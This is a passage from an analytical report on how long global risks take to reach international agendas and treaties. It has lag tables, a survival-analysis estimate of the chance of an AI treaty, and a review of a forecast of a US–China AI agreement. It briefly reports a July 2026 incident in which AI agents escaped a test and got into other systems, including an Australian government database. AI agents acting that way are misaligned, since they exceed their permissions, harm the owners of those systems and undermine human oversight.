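The most likely sequence is that AI's capabilities put it on the presidents' agenda by May, the July incident gave them a specific problem to address, and the two governments chose the response that limited them least. One incident cannot establish this, and a dialogue begun in May might have produced an alert system without the incident.

### How far the experts agree

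In Haas's theory, how fast a risk reaches international agendas depends on expert agreement, and the four outside speakers at the Security Council agreed on one remedy, sharing more information. According to Xinhua's *UN meeting calls for stronger governance, global cooperation on frontier AI* (2026), Bengio, who co-chairs the UN's scientific panel, asked for a common definition of AI incidents and a shared system for reporting them. Altman wanted fast and accurate reporting, with secure ways to share warnings. Amodei wanted countries to notify one another of incidents that matter for global security. Delangue suggested that companies should have to share full records of what their agents did.

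Bengio, Amodei and Delangue disagreed about the main dangers of AI. Bengio named three: catastrophic misuse, the concentration of power and the loss of control. Amodei named misuse and loss of control, and proposed that countries start with narrow agreements, such as a ban on using AI to develop biological weapons, with ways to verify them. Delangue, whose company AI agents had attacked, thought the greater danger was that only a few companies and countries would have powerful AI. He warned against "fear-based narratives" and science-fiction imagery, and wanted more open-source AI. Many people who worry about misuse want less of it, because nobody can withdraw a model once its developers have released it for download.

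Experts largely agree that criminals use AI for fraud, hacking and fake sexual images. They disagree about how much it helps people make biological weapons and, above all, about whether a loss of control could be catastrophic. In 2023 Katja Grace and colleagues surveyed 2,778 researchers for *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*. The median respondent gave a 5 per cent chance of an outcome as bad as human extinction, and between 38 and 51 per cent of respondents, depending on the question, put the chance at 10 per cent or more. Only about 15 per cent of those invited replied, and opinion has probably moved since. The first *International AI Safety Report*, which Bengio chaired for some thirty governments, recorded in January 2025 that some experts considered loss of control implausible and others considered it likely. Yann LeCun, who shared the Turing Award with Hinton and Bengio,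 has long dismissed fears that AI could cause human extinction.

The July incident settled part of this argument by showing that AI agents can break out of a test and get into other people's systems. It did not show whether people could permanently fail to stop such agents. The ozone chemists of 1985 were also unsure how large the damage would be, but AI experts have a further disagreement, since some of them think AI is the best defence against its own dangers.

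### Why Washington rejects "global governance"

American officials talk to China about incidents and join voluntary summits, but their objections extend beyond treaties to any universal body that sets rules for AI or acquires the authority to do so. In September 2025, Kratsios told the Security Council that the United States rejected attempts by international bodies to control AI centrally. In February 2026, the United States and Paraguay cast the only votes against appointing the UN panel's members.

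The Trump administration opposes international rules on AI for three reasons. It believes that rules slow companies down and that China would gain from the delay. It also thinks national law is enough, as Trump argued in his remark about the Department of Justice. Finally, the United States has one of 193 votes in the General Assembly, but its companies build many of the leading systems, so a UN rule could bind American firms more than any others. The Soviet Union reasoned in much the same way about the atomic energy commission in 1945.

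Few UN members have a laboratory capable of building a frontier model, and a forum of every government is badly suited to judging technical tests that change every few months. But countries without such laboratories also bear the risk. An American company's AI agent got into an Australian government database, and Australians had no vote on the American rules for testing it. A direct line between Washington and Beijing would not have warned Australia.

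Washington's position may not last, because it has already changed once. Under Biden, the United States proposed the General Assembly's first resolution on AI and signed the Council of Europe convention. Less than a year later, the Trump administration declined to sign the Paris declaration. The American attitude to cyber talks changed just as abruptly under a new president in 2009. China has supported the UN more consistently, and in July 2025 it proposed a world organisation for AI cooperation. It benefits from a forum where developing countries, many of them friendly to it, have most of the votes. When a reporter asked in September whether China's dialogue with Washington meant it had moved towards the American approach, the foreign ministry replied that it wanted both.

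### Dates and lags

The agenda lag runs from Bostrom's book to the Security Council meeting of July 2023, because the texts before that meeting were about AI ethics in general. If the OECD principles counted as agenda entry, the agenda lag would fall to 4 years 10 months and the treaty lag would already be at least 7 years 6 months.

There is no binding global instrument, so the case is censored. The Council of Europe convention is regional in origin. Several countries outside Europe helped draft it and can join, but most others need an invitation, as they do for the Budapest Convention on cybercrime. Counting the Council of Europe convention would give a misleading treaty lag of about 14 months, because its drafting began in 2022, before governments had taken up general-purpose AI, and it mostly concerns other risks. UNESCO's members agreed in 2019 to draft their recommendation, but that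 mandate was on ethics.

| | General-purpose AI, as of December 2026 |
|---|---|
| Warning date | July 2014 |
| Agenda entry | 18 July 2023, by a Security Council meeting |
| Negotiating mandate | None yet |
| Binding global instrument | None yet |
| Agenda lag | 9 years |
| Treaty lag | At least 3 years 4 months |
| Negotiation time | Treaty negotiations never started |

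## What sped the cases up and what slowed them down

The Security Council met on AI less than eight months after ChatGPT appeared, but nine years after Bostrom's warning. Atomic weapons and human cloning also reached the agenda soon after a shock, but most of the other risks got there without one, which is a reason to doubt that shocks are the main cause of speed. Coding all the cases on the same four causes, once for agenda entry and again for the treaty, makes exceptions like these easier to find.

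### The four causes in each case

The table has two rows for each of ten risks, counting nanomaterials and solar geoengineering separately. The first row covers the time from the warning date to agenda entry. The second covers the time from entry to the first binding global instrument, or to December 2026 if there is none. The landmine rows cover the campaign for a ban, and the cyber rows cover operations by governments. The last column gives the position of the strongest states at each stage.

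| Risk and period | Shock | Expert agreement | Campaign | Great powers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Atomic weapons, to entry (171 days) | Hiroshima and Nagasaki | High on the danger | Small: scientists lobbied | For: every state with a veto sponsored the resolution |
| Atomic weapons, to test ban (17 years 6 months) | Castle Bravo, Cuban crisis | Partial: doubts about detecting underground tests | Large: mass petitions | Deadlocked over inspection, then for a partial ban |
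| Ozone, to entry (2 years 8 months) | None | Partial: a mechanism but no measured loss | Small: pressure over spray cans | Mildly for: the meeting was in Washington |
| Ozone, to convention (8 years) | None; news of the hole came eight weeks later | Partial: forecasts kept changing | Small | Split over which limits to set |
| Recombinant DNA, to entry (8 years 9 months) | None | High on precautions | Small: local critics | Indifferent: laboratories already had rules |
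| Recombinant DNA, to protocol (17 years 7 months) | None | High on laboratories, lower on crops | Small: developing countries did most of the pushing | Against: the United States opposed strict rules |
| Human cloning, to entry (26 years) | Dolly, in the last eleven weeks | Low on feasibility, then high on the danger | None | For: condemnation cost nothing |
| Human cloning, since entry (over 29 years) | None confirmed | High on cloned babies, split on embryos | Small | Split: the United States wanted a wider ban than Britain or China |
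| Landmines, to entry (2 years 3 months) | None | High: surgeons had documented the injuries | Large | Indifferent: an export moratorium cost little |
| Landmines, to ban (3 years 11 months) | None | High on the injuries | Large, with Canada's help | Against: the United States, Russia and China stayed out |
| Cyber operations, to entry (about 2½ years) | None | Partial: the threat was mostly hypothetical | None | Split: Russia for, the United States lukewarm |
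| Cyber operations, since entry (28 years) | Several large attacks | Split on how the law applies | Small | Split: Russia asks for a treaty, the United States refuses |
| Nanomaterials, to entry (3 years 5 months) | A false alarm, after governments had begun work | Partial: agreed on the need for tests | Small | For testing |
| Nanomaterials, since entry (over 20 years) | None | High: the danger depends on the particle | Small | Indifferent: nobody proposed a treaty |
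| Solar geoengineering, to entry (4 years 2 months) | None | Split on research | Small | Indifferent: the decision was only a request |
| Solar geoengineering, since entry (over 16 years) | None | Split on research | Growing | The United States resisted a UN assessment; others were undecided |
| Autonomous weapons, to entry (6 years 3 months) | None | Partial: some roboticists warned | Large from 2012 | Indifferent: the mandate was for one meeting |
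| Autonomous weapons, since entry (13 years) | None confirmed | Split on definitions | Large | Against: Russia and the United States refused a binding mandate |
| General-purpose AI, to entry (9 years) | ChatGPT | Split on loss of control | Small: open letters | For discussion |
| General-purpose AI, since entry (over 3 years) | Escaped agents, July 2026 | Split on loss of control, agreed on sharing incident reports | Growing: company staff and executives | Split: the United States rejects global rules, China wants the UN to lead |

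### Shocks

Seven of the ten risks reached the agenda without a real shock. When a shock did come, governments acted quickly, 171 days after Hiroshima and eleven weeks after the news of Dolly. But before the shocks came, they had ignored Watson's warning about cloning for 26 years and Bostrom's about AI for eight, so cloning and AI were the slowest of the ten when measured from the warning. The risks without a shock took between 2 years 3 months and 8 years 9 months. Perhaps a risk has to wait for a shock mainly when nobody is pushing for action on it. UNEP did so for ozone and aid workers did so for landmines, while Watson's warning about cloning was a magazine article.

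Shocks were not enough either. The birth of gene-edited children in 2018 was at least as startling as the birth of a cloned sheep, but WHO's member governments left the subject to a panel of experts.

Shocks did even less to produce treaties. Despite several large cyberattacks, no treaty limits what governments do to each other's networks. The test ban came more than nine years after Castle Bravo. Governments agreed on the Mine Ban Treaty and the Cartagena Protocol without any sudden disaster. Shocks helped most when a proposal already existed, as with the hotline after the Cuban missile crisis and the CFC cuts after the ozone hole.

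*Evolution of Treaties* (Bennett, 2025) gives disasters a much larger role. For this study, published by the Secure World Foundation, which works on space security, Bennett identified 35 arms control treaties, examined ten in detail and interviewed 21 diplomats and other specialists. Bennett chose the ten for their ratifications, compliance, reduction of harm and variety, and concluded that the great majority of successful treaties responded to a destructive event or an urgent threat. The few exceptions, such as the ban on blinding lasers, concerned weapons of doubtful military value.

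The disagreement is partly about definitions. Bennett counts the steady toll of landmines and the ongoing threat of nuclear war as urgent problems that prompted treaties, but neither was a sudden event. Some of the disagreement also comes from how cases were selected. Bennett had intended to examine initiatives that failed completely, but the interviewees could not identify them precisely enough. Even if most treaties in a sample of successes followed a disaster, the sample can't show how many disasters led to no treaty.

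Bennett's argument about preparation fits the cases better. Governments can agree on an arms treaty only when several political conditions hold at once. This may happen suddenly, so most of the technical work has to be done beforehand. Government scientists had worked on ways to verify a chemical weapons ban for about thirty years before the end of the Cold War made the 1992 convention possible. Others had done the same for a complete nuclear test ban, which moved forward once Bill Clinton became president. Political conditions can also worsen. Interviewees told Bennett that the United States and the Soviet Union had been discussing a ban on anti-satellite weapons, but dropped it when Soviet troops invaded Afghanistan.

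Landmines are an exception to the rule about preparation, because nobody had drafted a treaty when Canada announced its deadline. Starting without a draft may have been possible only because the treaty banned a simple object and didn't need an elaborate inspection system.

### Expert agreement

Agreement among experts was a poor predictor of how fast a risk reached the agenda. Physicists in 1945, biologists in 1973 and war surgeons in 1991 agreed about as fully as experts ever do, yet governments took 171 days to respond to the physicists, nearly nine years to respond to the biologists and just over two years to respond to the surgeons. Agreement was not necessary either, since cyber operations reached the agenda in about two and a half years on the strength of a threat that the Russian foreign minister called potential. Agreement clearly helped ozone, which had no disaster and only a small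 campaign. It may have lengthened the wait for recombinant DNA, because the biologists regulated themselves.

Cloning is the clearest case of consensus without a treaty. Nearly all experts and governments opposed the creation of cloned babies, but there is still no worldwide ban. The Montreal Protocol, by contrast, was signed in 1987 without full scientific agreement. Chemists could not yet explain the ozone hole and were still revising their forecasts of global ozone loss. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) nevertheless lists clear scientific consensus among the conditions that made the protocol work, along with alternative technologies and financial help for developing countries.

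The negotiators in Montreal agreed to cut production of five named chemicals. Cloning experts agreed on the danger, but governments argued over the scope of the ban. Agreement on a remedy seems to help a treaty more than agreement on the size of the risk. There is little agreement on either for AI, apart from widespread support for sharing incident reports.

### Campaigns

Campaigns played no part in getting several risks, including cloning and cyber operations, onto international agendas, but they made a large difference for landmines and autonomous weapons. Governments made no decision for five years after Sharkey's warning about killer robots, then agreed to a meeting within a year of the Human Rights Watch report.

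The same campaigners who won a landmine ban have spent thirteen years on autonomous weapons without getting a binding treaty, so a strong campaign does not guarantee one. Nor does a treaty always need a strong campaign. The Cartagena Protocol came mainly from pressure by developing countries, and governments negotiated the Vienna Convention with little public attention. But when the great powers oppose a treaty, somebody has to organise the states that want one, and campaigners did much of the organising for the landmine ban.

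Public health offers a better comparison than these cases because researchers have matched successful campaigns with less successful ones. *Four Challenges That Global Health Networks Face* (Shiffman, 2017) draws on studies of eight networks, six of which form three pairs: tuberculosis and pneumonia, maternal and newborn deaths, and tobacco and alcohol. In each pair, the first problem received more attention from policymakers, although it did no more harm than the second.

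Tobacco got a binding treaty in 2003, while alcohol got a non-binding WHO strategy in 2010, which Shiffman found had had minimal effect on national priorities. The tobacco network agreed that smoking was a public health threat and that the industry spread it. Its main alliance grew from 60 organisations in 1999 to about 500. Alcohol campaigners, most of them researchers from rich countries, disagreed about whether drinking was an issue of public health, medicine or individual behaviour. *Comparing Global Alcohol and Tobacco Control Efforts* (Gneiting and Schmitz, 2016) also emphasises the tobacco campaigners' agreement on solutions and their reach beyond public health.

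The campaign against maternal deaths allows a comparison before and after its members agreed on priorities. It began in 1987, and for years its members argued over whether to put skilled help at every birth or emergency care first. They settled on a common programme in the mid-2000s. Within a few years they had helped to attract an estimated $40 billion in commitments for women's and children's health, though not all of that was new money. Meanwhile, governments had set a target for reducing maternal deaths and were falling behind it, so the campaign's internal agreement does not fully explain the commitments.

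Gneiting (2016) points out in *What explains advocacy success in setting global agendas?* that all such campaigns need a narrow message and a broad coalition, but every new ally brings a different view of the problem. The landmine campaign managed both because a total ban was easy for anyone to support. Concerns about AI are much harder to combine into one demand because people who fear extinction, fraud or being left without the technology want different things from governments.

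Other researchers doubt that the networks deserve so much credit. *State Support*, a published reply to Shiffman, argues that networks are effective only if states support them. Casswell (2017), in *Global Alcohol Harm Network*, blames the alcohol companies, which learned from what happened to the tobacco industry and shaped the public's view of the problem to suit themselves. The three explanations are hard to separate. For example, a well-organised opponent can cause the divisions that Shiffman treats as a weakness of the network.

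Comparing the pairs also reveals little about speed, because campaigners started at different times. *The Internationalisation of Tobacco Control, 1950–2010* (Reubi and Berridge, 2016) traces international work on tobacco back to informal contacts between cancer researchers in the 1950s, about half a century before the treaty. According to Gneiting, people still thought the treaty highly unrealistic a few years before governments adopted it.

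### Great-power interest

The great powers did not jointly try to keep a risk off the agenda in any of the ten cases. Most of them were indifferent or mildly in favour, because the first step was only a meeting, a study or a request. These cases therefore suggest that a risk can reach an agenda without the great powers' active support. They can't show what happens when the great powers object, because a risk that those powers had kept off every agenda would probably be too obscure to appear in the table.

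Research on civil wars helps fill this gap. *Civil Conflict and Agenda-Setting Speed in the United Nations Security Council* (Binder and Golub, 2020) followed 276 episodes of civil conflict from 1990 to the end of 2016. Just under 30 per cent reached the Council's agenda. The average wait was just over three years, but this is an underestimate because the calculation treats conflicts still waiting when observation ended as if they had reached the agenda at that point.

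Any nine of the Security Council's fifteen members can add an item to its agenda, and the five permanent members cannot veto the addition. Binder and Golub used survival analysis, which includes conflicts that never reached the agenda, to estimate how each factor changes the chance that a conflict not yet on the agenda will reach it at any given moment.

| Factor | Change in the chance of reaching the agenda |
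|---|---|
| More than one permanent member has an alliance with the country | About 70 per cent lower |
| A permanent member borders the country | 80 per cent lower |
| Much larger arms transfers from permanent members | 89 per cent lower |
| About 200 more civilian deaths | About 67 per cent higher |
| Four or more elected members have an alliance with the country | More than three times as high |
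| An elected member borders the country | 40 per cent lower |

So great powers can delay a discussion without a veto, apparently by quieter means, while civilian deaths speed it up. Alliances with several elected members make a conflict more likely to reach the agenda, but a shared border or heavy trade with them makes it less likely. *Selective Attention*, which covers 1989 to 2019, also finds that deaths attract the Council's attention. It finds that conflicts are more likely to reach the agenda when members' interests in them diverge, but Binder and Golub found that a more divided Council was slower. The two results may be compatible, because Binder and Golub used General Assembly votes to measure how far members' general foreign policies differed. A dispute over one particular war gives at least one side a reason to call a meeting. Similarly, Russia brought cyber operations to the UN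 in 1998 because it was worried about an American lead.

A civil war is already killing people, and a Council meeting about it can embarrass a particular ally, unlike a first discussion of a technology risk such as nanoparticles. The Security Council results are therefore probably most relevant to risks in which a great power has a large stake from the beginning, such as solar geoengineering, where the United States resisted a UN assessment in 2019.

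The great powers' acceptance seems necessary for a treaty that limits what they do. The test ban, the Non-Proliferation Treaty and the Montreal Protocol all waited until the strongest states wanted them. Bennett likewise found that nuclear treaties without the backing of a major nuclear power achieved little. Other states can make treaties without the great powers' acceptance, as they did on landmines and cluster munitions, and the United States has never joined the Cartagena Protocol. Great-power support is also not enough to secure a treaty. All the veto powers sponsored the atomic energy commission in 1946, and all of them wanted to ban cloned babies, but they disagreed over terms both times.

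### Substitutes, definitions and decision rules

The four suspected causes leave out several things that made a visible difference, especially to treaties. One is how much states lose by giving up a technology. CFCs had substitutes, and mines had rarely decided a battle. Bennett found that all ten treaties covered weapons that were of limited use compared with the alternatives, including nuclear warheads that the superpowers had in excess. Weapons can also become useful again, as mines and cluster munitions have in the war in Ukraine. Differences in military value help to explain why similar campaigns won a ban on landmines but not on autonomous weapons, though these differences had little effect on agenda entry.

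A treaty is also easier to write for an object that inspectors can recognise. Diplomats could name five CFCs and describe a mine, but they have struggled to define autonomy. In *Dual Use Deception*, Vaynman and Volpe (2023) argue that arms control is possible for technologies with both civilian and military uses, but that two problems make inspection difficult. If a weapon looks like ordinary equipment, inspectors have to examine a great deal to verify compliance. If the technology is also used throughout an economy and its armed forces, those inspections expose secrets. Bennett describes technologies with both problems as lying in a dead zone for arms control, with the exception of biological weapons, which were banned in 1972 by a treaty that has no inspection system and that the Soviet Union secretly broke. AI has both problems, although controls on advanced chips might partly avoid the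 first.

A forum's decision rule affects whether states agree on a treaty much more than whether an issue reaches the agenda. The consensus requirement stopped a ban on mines but not the one on blinding lasers, and a majority vote opened the cybercrime talks despite strong opposition. The rule matters when a member objects strongly, and leaving the forum helps only if the other states are willing to act without that member. So far, supporters of a treaty on autonomous weapons have not been willing to do so.

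Some proposals failed because their sponsors asked for more than others would accept. The cloning treaty collapsed after opponents of embryo research widened it, and Baruch added a demand about the veto to a plan that already had little chance. Narrower proposals could also fail, as Switzerland and Monaco's second geoengineering draft did after they limited it to solar methods.

Finally, some risks shrank, including those from recombinant bacteria and self-copying machines, so a long wait for a treaty on them is not a sign of obstruction.

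### Too early to agree, too late to change

In *A theory of international technology regulation*, Rabitz (2025) offers an explanation for why so many international rules on technology are weak. When a technology is new, nobody can be confident about its risks or commercial value, so governments cannot tell what they would give up by agreeing to a rule. A few countries also hold most of the expertise and patents. They mostly see the benefits and want few restrictions, while the others mostly see the risks and want controls or a share of the technology. Governments therefore settle for guidelines and declarations.

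As a technology spreads, its effects become clearer, so a binding agreement becomes easier to reach. But by then companies, regulators and the early guidelines have developed around the technology, which makes it harder to change course. Social scientists call this lock-in. Governments tend to turn the existing guidelines into law without making them much stricter.

Rabitz illustrates the early stage with synthetic biology, where governments have produced only non-binding decisions and guidance. Nuclear power illustrates the late stage. The Chernobyl accident in 1986 was a very large shock that sped up the legal process but left most of the rules' content unchanged. Within a year, governments adopted two conventions, which covered early warning of accidents and help afterwards, but not prevention. These mostly gave legal force to existing practice. A safety convention followed in 1994, also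 based largely on existing technical standards, with weak rules on reporting and compliance.

The first half of the theory fits the cases well. Voluntary norms came first for cyber operations, and AI has had a series of summit declarations. Soft texts can also reduce the pressure for a treaty. According to *Current developments in the Global Governance arena*, calls for an alcohol treaty faded once WHO adopted its alcohol strategy, and returned only later. Supporters of a treaty on autonomous weapons could face the same problem if the talks end in a voluntary framework.

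Rabitz's claim that lock-in makes late action difficult has two large exceptions. Governments agreed to halve the use of CFCs and then to end it, although a mature industry depended on the chemicals. Armies had stocked anti-personnel mines for decades when the 1997 treaty replaced weak rules on their use with a total ban. CFCs were easier to give up because substitutes existed, and mines because they had low military value. Rabitz describes a tendency that varies between technologies, so these exceptions limit the theory more than they refute it. Whether better nuclear rules were available in the 1990s is also a matter of judgement, since nobody can observe what would have happened without lock-in.

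Rabitz applies the theory to AI and points to deep uncertainty and the concentration of research in a few countries. But that concentration could make agreement easier. Bennett suggests that treaties on weapons of mass destruction have done relatively well partly because few states needed to agree. If only two countries can build the most dangerous systems, they might reach a bargain more easily than 193 governments, provided both feel vulnerable. Waiting until the technology has spread would remove that advantage.

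### How far to trust the comparison

Ten risks are very few for testing four causes. Even if each cause has only three possible values, there are 81 combinations, and the table contains only a few of them. Hiroshima, the physicists' warnings and the support of the great powers all came in 1945, so that case cannot show which mattered most. The cases also influenced each other. Campaigners against autonomous weapons learned from landmines, and the drafters of the climate convention could copy the one on ozone.

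All ten risks in the table are well known, and all reached an agenda of some kind. The table omits mirror life, which has not reached one, and forgotten warnings. It is therefore better evidence about what happens to risks after governments notice them than about why governments notice them. The entries are also unequal, since a Security Council meeting is a larger step than an OECD working party.

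Hindsight is the hardest problem to correct, because coders can easily call a campaign large after it has won or infer a government's interests from its vote. Another coder could reasonably describe the AI experts of 2023 as mostly in agreement, given who signed the extinction statement, or treat the Cambodian peace agreement as the shock behind the landmine campaign. Either change would alter the counts, though not the main exceptions, such as the attacks on computer networks that led to no treaty.

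Researchers can avoid some of this by coding the open cases now. For mirror life, as of December 2026, there has been no shock, experts largely agree that nobody should build a mirror bacterium, the campaign is small and no great power has objected. Ozone and recombinant DNA both looked similar to mirror life in 1976, but governments met on ozone one year later and on recombinant DNA six years later.

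## Base rates and what they imply for AI governance timelines

Similar-looking risks have taken very different lengths of time to reach international agendas, so knowing what speeds them up is not enough to make a forecast. Forecasters usually start from a base rate, which is how often or how fast something happened in a set of comparable past cases (a reference class), and then adjust for what is different this time. The ten risks form one small reference class. Political scientists have assembled larger ones, but these contain only agreements that governments finished.

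### The lags together

The table lists the risks in order of agenda lag.

| Risk | Agenda lag | Treaty lag, as of December 2026 | First binding global instrument |
|---|---|---|---|
| Atomic weapons | 171 days | 17 years 6 months | Partial Test Ban Treaty, 1963 |
| Landmines (the campaign for a ban) | 2 years 3 months | 3 years 11 months | Mine Ban Treaty, 1997 |
| Cyber operations | About 2½ years | At least 28 years | None |
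| Ozone depletion | 2 years 8 months | 8 years | Vienna Convention, 1985 |
| Nanomaterials | 3 years 5 months | At least 20 years | None |
| Solar geoengineering | 4 years 2 months | At least 16 years 1 month | None |
| Autonomous weapons | 6 years 3 months | At least 13 years | None |
| Recombinant DNA | 8 years 9 months | 17 years 7 months | Cartagena Protocol, 2000 |
| General-purpose AI | 9 years | At least 3 years 4 months | None |
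| Human cloning | 26 years | At least 29 years 6 months | None |
| Median | About 3 years 10 months | No simple median, since six have no treaty | |
| Range | 171 days to 26 years | 3 years 11 months to 17 years 7 months, for the four treaties | |

Adding the 1980 mine protocol, cybercrime and climate change to the cases raises the median agenda lag from 3 years 10 months to 6 years 3 months. Mirror life would reach the agenda in autumn 2028 if its lag matched the lower median, and in early 2031 if it matched the higher one. AI is already on the agenda, so a forecast for it depends on the treaty lags.

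### Counting the risks that are still waiting

Six of the ten risks still have no treaty, so their treaty lags are censored. Leaving them out would give a median lag of about 12 years 9 months, but would ignore 28 years of argument over cyber operations. Treating their waits so far as complete would be just as wrong, because it would count AI as having a treaty after 3 years 4 months.

Survival analysis, which Binder and Golub used for civil wars, avoids both mistakes by counting each risk for as long as anyone has been able to observe it. The simplest version, the Kaplan–Meier estimate, can be calculated by hand. Each time a risk gets a treaty, we divide the number of observed risks still without one by the number under observation just before. The estimate is the product of these fractions.

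AI leaves the count at 3 years 4 months because its outcome after that is unknown. Nine risks remain in the count at 3 years 11 months, the time of the Mine Ban Treaty. Autonomous weapons leave at 13 years and solar geoengineering at 16, so only five risks remain at the time of the test ban.

| Time since agenda entry | Treaty | Risks under observation | Share still without a treaty |
|---|---|---|---|
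| 3 years 11 months | Mine Ban Treaty | 9 | 8/9 = 89% |
| 8 years | Vienna Convention | 8 | 89% × 7/8 = 78% |
| 17 years 6 months | Partial Test Ban Treaty | 5 | 78% × 4/5 = 62% |
| 17 years 7 months | Cartagena Protocol | 4 | 62% × 3/4 = 47% |

About 89 per cent of the risks still had no treaty after 5 years, 78 per cent after 10 and 47 per cent after 20. These percentages apply to AI without adjustment, because no other risk got a treaty within 3 years 4 months. They imply an 11 per cent chance of a global treaty on AI by July 2028, 22 per cent by July 2033 and 53 per cent by July 2043. The chance by the end of 2030 is also 11 per cent, because no treaty in the sample arrived between the fourth year and the eighth. A global treaty on AI could be as weak as the Vienna Convention. Counting the Montreal Protocol as the ozone treaty instead of the Vienna Convention raises the share of risks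 without a treaty after 10 years to 89 per cent.

The estimated median wait is 17 years 7 months, but the share of risks still waiting barely falls far enough to give a median. If the Non-Proliferation Treaty replaces the test ban, the median rises to 22 years 5 months. Adding cybercrime as an eleventh case raises it to 41 years. If only a treaty on laboratory experiments counts for recombinant DNA, the share still waiting never falls below half, so there is no median. The usual 95 per cent interval for the 20-year figure runs from about 10 to 84 per cent. The cases therefore give no reliable median, though they suggest that a typical risk waits more than ten years.

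The method also assumes that risks which drop out of the count had the same prospects as those that stayed in. That is doubtful for nanomaterials, which will probably never get a treaty. This does not affect the figures for the first 20 years, however, because nanomaterials were still in the count.

### How long negotiations take

Most of a treaty lag passes before formal negotiations begin. Negotiations took 4 years 9 months of the test ban's 17.5-year lag, and under three weeks of the mine ban's lag of nearly four years. The median negotiation time for the eight treaties timed in the case sections is about 2 years 7 months.

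A larger sample gives a similar figure. Moser and Rose's *Why Do Trade Negotiations Take So Long?* found that talks for 88 regional trade agreements lasted 28 months on average, and longer when more countries took part. The Council of Europe's AI convention took roughly two years, according to GPPi's *Global AI Regulation at a Time of Transformation* (2026).

The best data on multilateral agreements in general come from *International Multilateral Agreement Negotiations* (Gilligan and Simonelli, 2006). The database covers 170 agreements and records how long the talks lasted, who made the first proposal and how many states negotiated. *Bargaining over International Multilateral Agreements* (Simonelli, 2011) used 168 agreements to test what affects the length of talks. When an intergovernmental organisation made the first proposal, talks on security were longer and talks on other subjects were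 shorter.

Simonelli's finding suggests that if governments treat frontier AI as a security matter, negotiations might move faster on a draft agreement from the United States or China than on one from the UN. But an international organisation may propose a security agreement because no strong state wants one, in which case the talks would have been slow whoever proposed the agreement.

The length of the commitment also matters. *Do Finite Duration Provisions Reduce International Bargaining Delay?* (Bearce, Eldredge and Jolliff, 2014) used a random sample of agreements on different subjects and found that those without an end date took twice as long to bargain as fixed-term or other short-term ones. If an agreement will bind a country for decades, its negotiators have more reason to hold out for better terms. Governments may also choose shorter durations for easier subjects, so adding an end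 date to a hard agreement might not halve its bargaining time.

Finke (2026), in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, recommends a fixed term for other reasons, arguing that nobody can yet say what would make further development safe and that states will want a way out if their view of the risks changes. Under Finke's proposal, states would cap the computing power that anyone may use to train an AI model. The agreement would end after five years unless the parties extended it by two years. During those five years, a new organisation would work out when it would be safe to relax the cap. If Bearce and colleagues are right, a fixed term might also shorten negotiations.

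Modest agreements are reached much faster than limits on weapons. Outlook India's *Slow Vs Quick* gives 12 months for the 1963 hotline and six months each for the later hotline agreements of 1971 and 1984. It gives three years for SALT I, the first US–Soviet agreement limiting strategic nuclear weapons, and ten years for START, which reduced them. The US–China channel for AI incidents came four months after the two presidents agreed to hold talks, which fits this pattern.

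### From signature to legal force

The treaty lags do not include the time a treaty takes to enter into force, which depends on ratification. KEI, an American group that works on intellectual property policy, compiled a table of dates for several dozen treaties. The 19 dated treaties that it classes as not mainly about intellectual property took about 2.9 years on average to enter into force, with a median of about 1.8. These figures correct the table's date for the mine ban, which entered into force in 1999, not 2009. Without the correction, the average is 3.4 years and the median 1.9.

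The table below takes some of those treaties and adds several from the case sections.

| Treaty | Ratifications needed | Time to entry into force |
|---|---|---|
| Partial Test Ban Treaty, 1963 | 3 | 2 months |
| Outer Space Treaty, 1966 | 5 | 10 months |
| Mine Ban Treaty, 1997 | 40 | 1 year 5 months |
| Non-Proliferation Treaty, 1968 | 43 | 1 year 8 months |
| WHO tobacco convention, 2003 | 40 | 1 year 9 months |
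| UN climate convention, 1992 | 50 | 1 year 10 months |
| Vienna Convention on ozone, 1985 | 20 | 3 years 6 months |
| Cartagena Protocol, 2000 | 50 | 3 years 7 months |
| Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties, 1969 | 35 | 10 years 8 months |

An agreement between two countries needs only two ratifications, but either country can hold it up. SALT II, signed in 1979, never entered into force because the US Senate did not approve it. Both governments nevertheless said they would respect its limits and largely did so for several years. A US–China agreement on AI could likewise take effect in practice before it had legal force, or without ever becoming a treaty.

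### Guest's forecast of a US–China agreement

In 2023 Oliver Guest, a researcher at the think tank Rethink Priorities, published an unusually explicit forecast about a possible agreement between the United States and China to regulate training runs, the large computations that produce new AI models. The agreement would aim to prevent a catastrophe caused by AI systems that pursue goals their developers did not intend, and it would not have to be a formal treaty.

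Guest thought such a deal would be impossible before a "risk awareness moment", after which people are so worried about extreme risks from AI that drastic measures become possible, though not certain. This moment resembles a focusing event but need not have a particular cause, and the worry might build up without any accident. Guest thought the moment would have to come among policy elites, and probably also the general public, in at least one of the two countries. That country's government could then offer the other something in return for joining.

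He put the chance of serious negotiations after such a moment at 40 per cent, provided that people concerned about long-term risks also pushed hard for an agreement. He multiplied a 60 per cent chance that the United States and some allies would agree informally on what they wanted from China by a 70 per cent chance that serious talks with China would then start, and rounded the result from 42 per cent.

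Guest used his own judgement for both numbers because he found no data on how many proposed agreements governments go on to make. He noted in favour of talks that an agreement would be a good way to reduce a danger that leaders would by then accept as real. He cited distrust of Chinese compliance, the burden of intrusive inspections and the wish to stay free to act as reasons against them.

Guest did have data on how long an agreement would take. He averaged five reference classes, giving most weight to those he thought most relevant.

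| Reference class | Weight | Average time in years | Contribution to the average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strategic nuclear agreements between Washington and Moscow | 10% | 3.4 | 0.34 |
| First agreements on key categories of nuclear weapons | 20% | 3.9 | 0.78 |
| Nuclear safeguards agreements between richer countries and the IAEA | 20% | 9.4 | 1.88 |
| Multilateral agreements since 1945 | 20% | 2.9 | 0.58 |
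| Multilateral security agreements since 1945 that a great power proposed | 30% | 3.2 | 0.96 |
| Weighted average | | | 4.5 |

Excluding the safeguards agreements would change the weighted average substantially, to 3.3 years. For these agreements, Guest counted from the year a country joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty to the year its safeguards agreement entered into force, whereas the last two classes use Simonelli's data, which run from the first written proposal to signature. Many of the countries in Guest's data had no plans for a bomb and no reason to hurry. The last two classes also overlap, since every agreement in the fifth is in the fourth.

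Guest then reduced the estimate to four years, because he expected frightened leaders to negotiate faster than their predecessors had. He kept the reduction small, partly because governments might deliberately go slowly while they learned which safety measures worked. His 90 per cent interval ran from two to eight years. He also thought there was a 70 per cent chance that the agreement would be in force, or mostly followed informally, within six months of signature. That would be quick by the standards of the treaties above, and the forecast assumes a high level of fear.

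### A worked example

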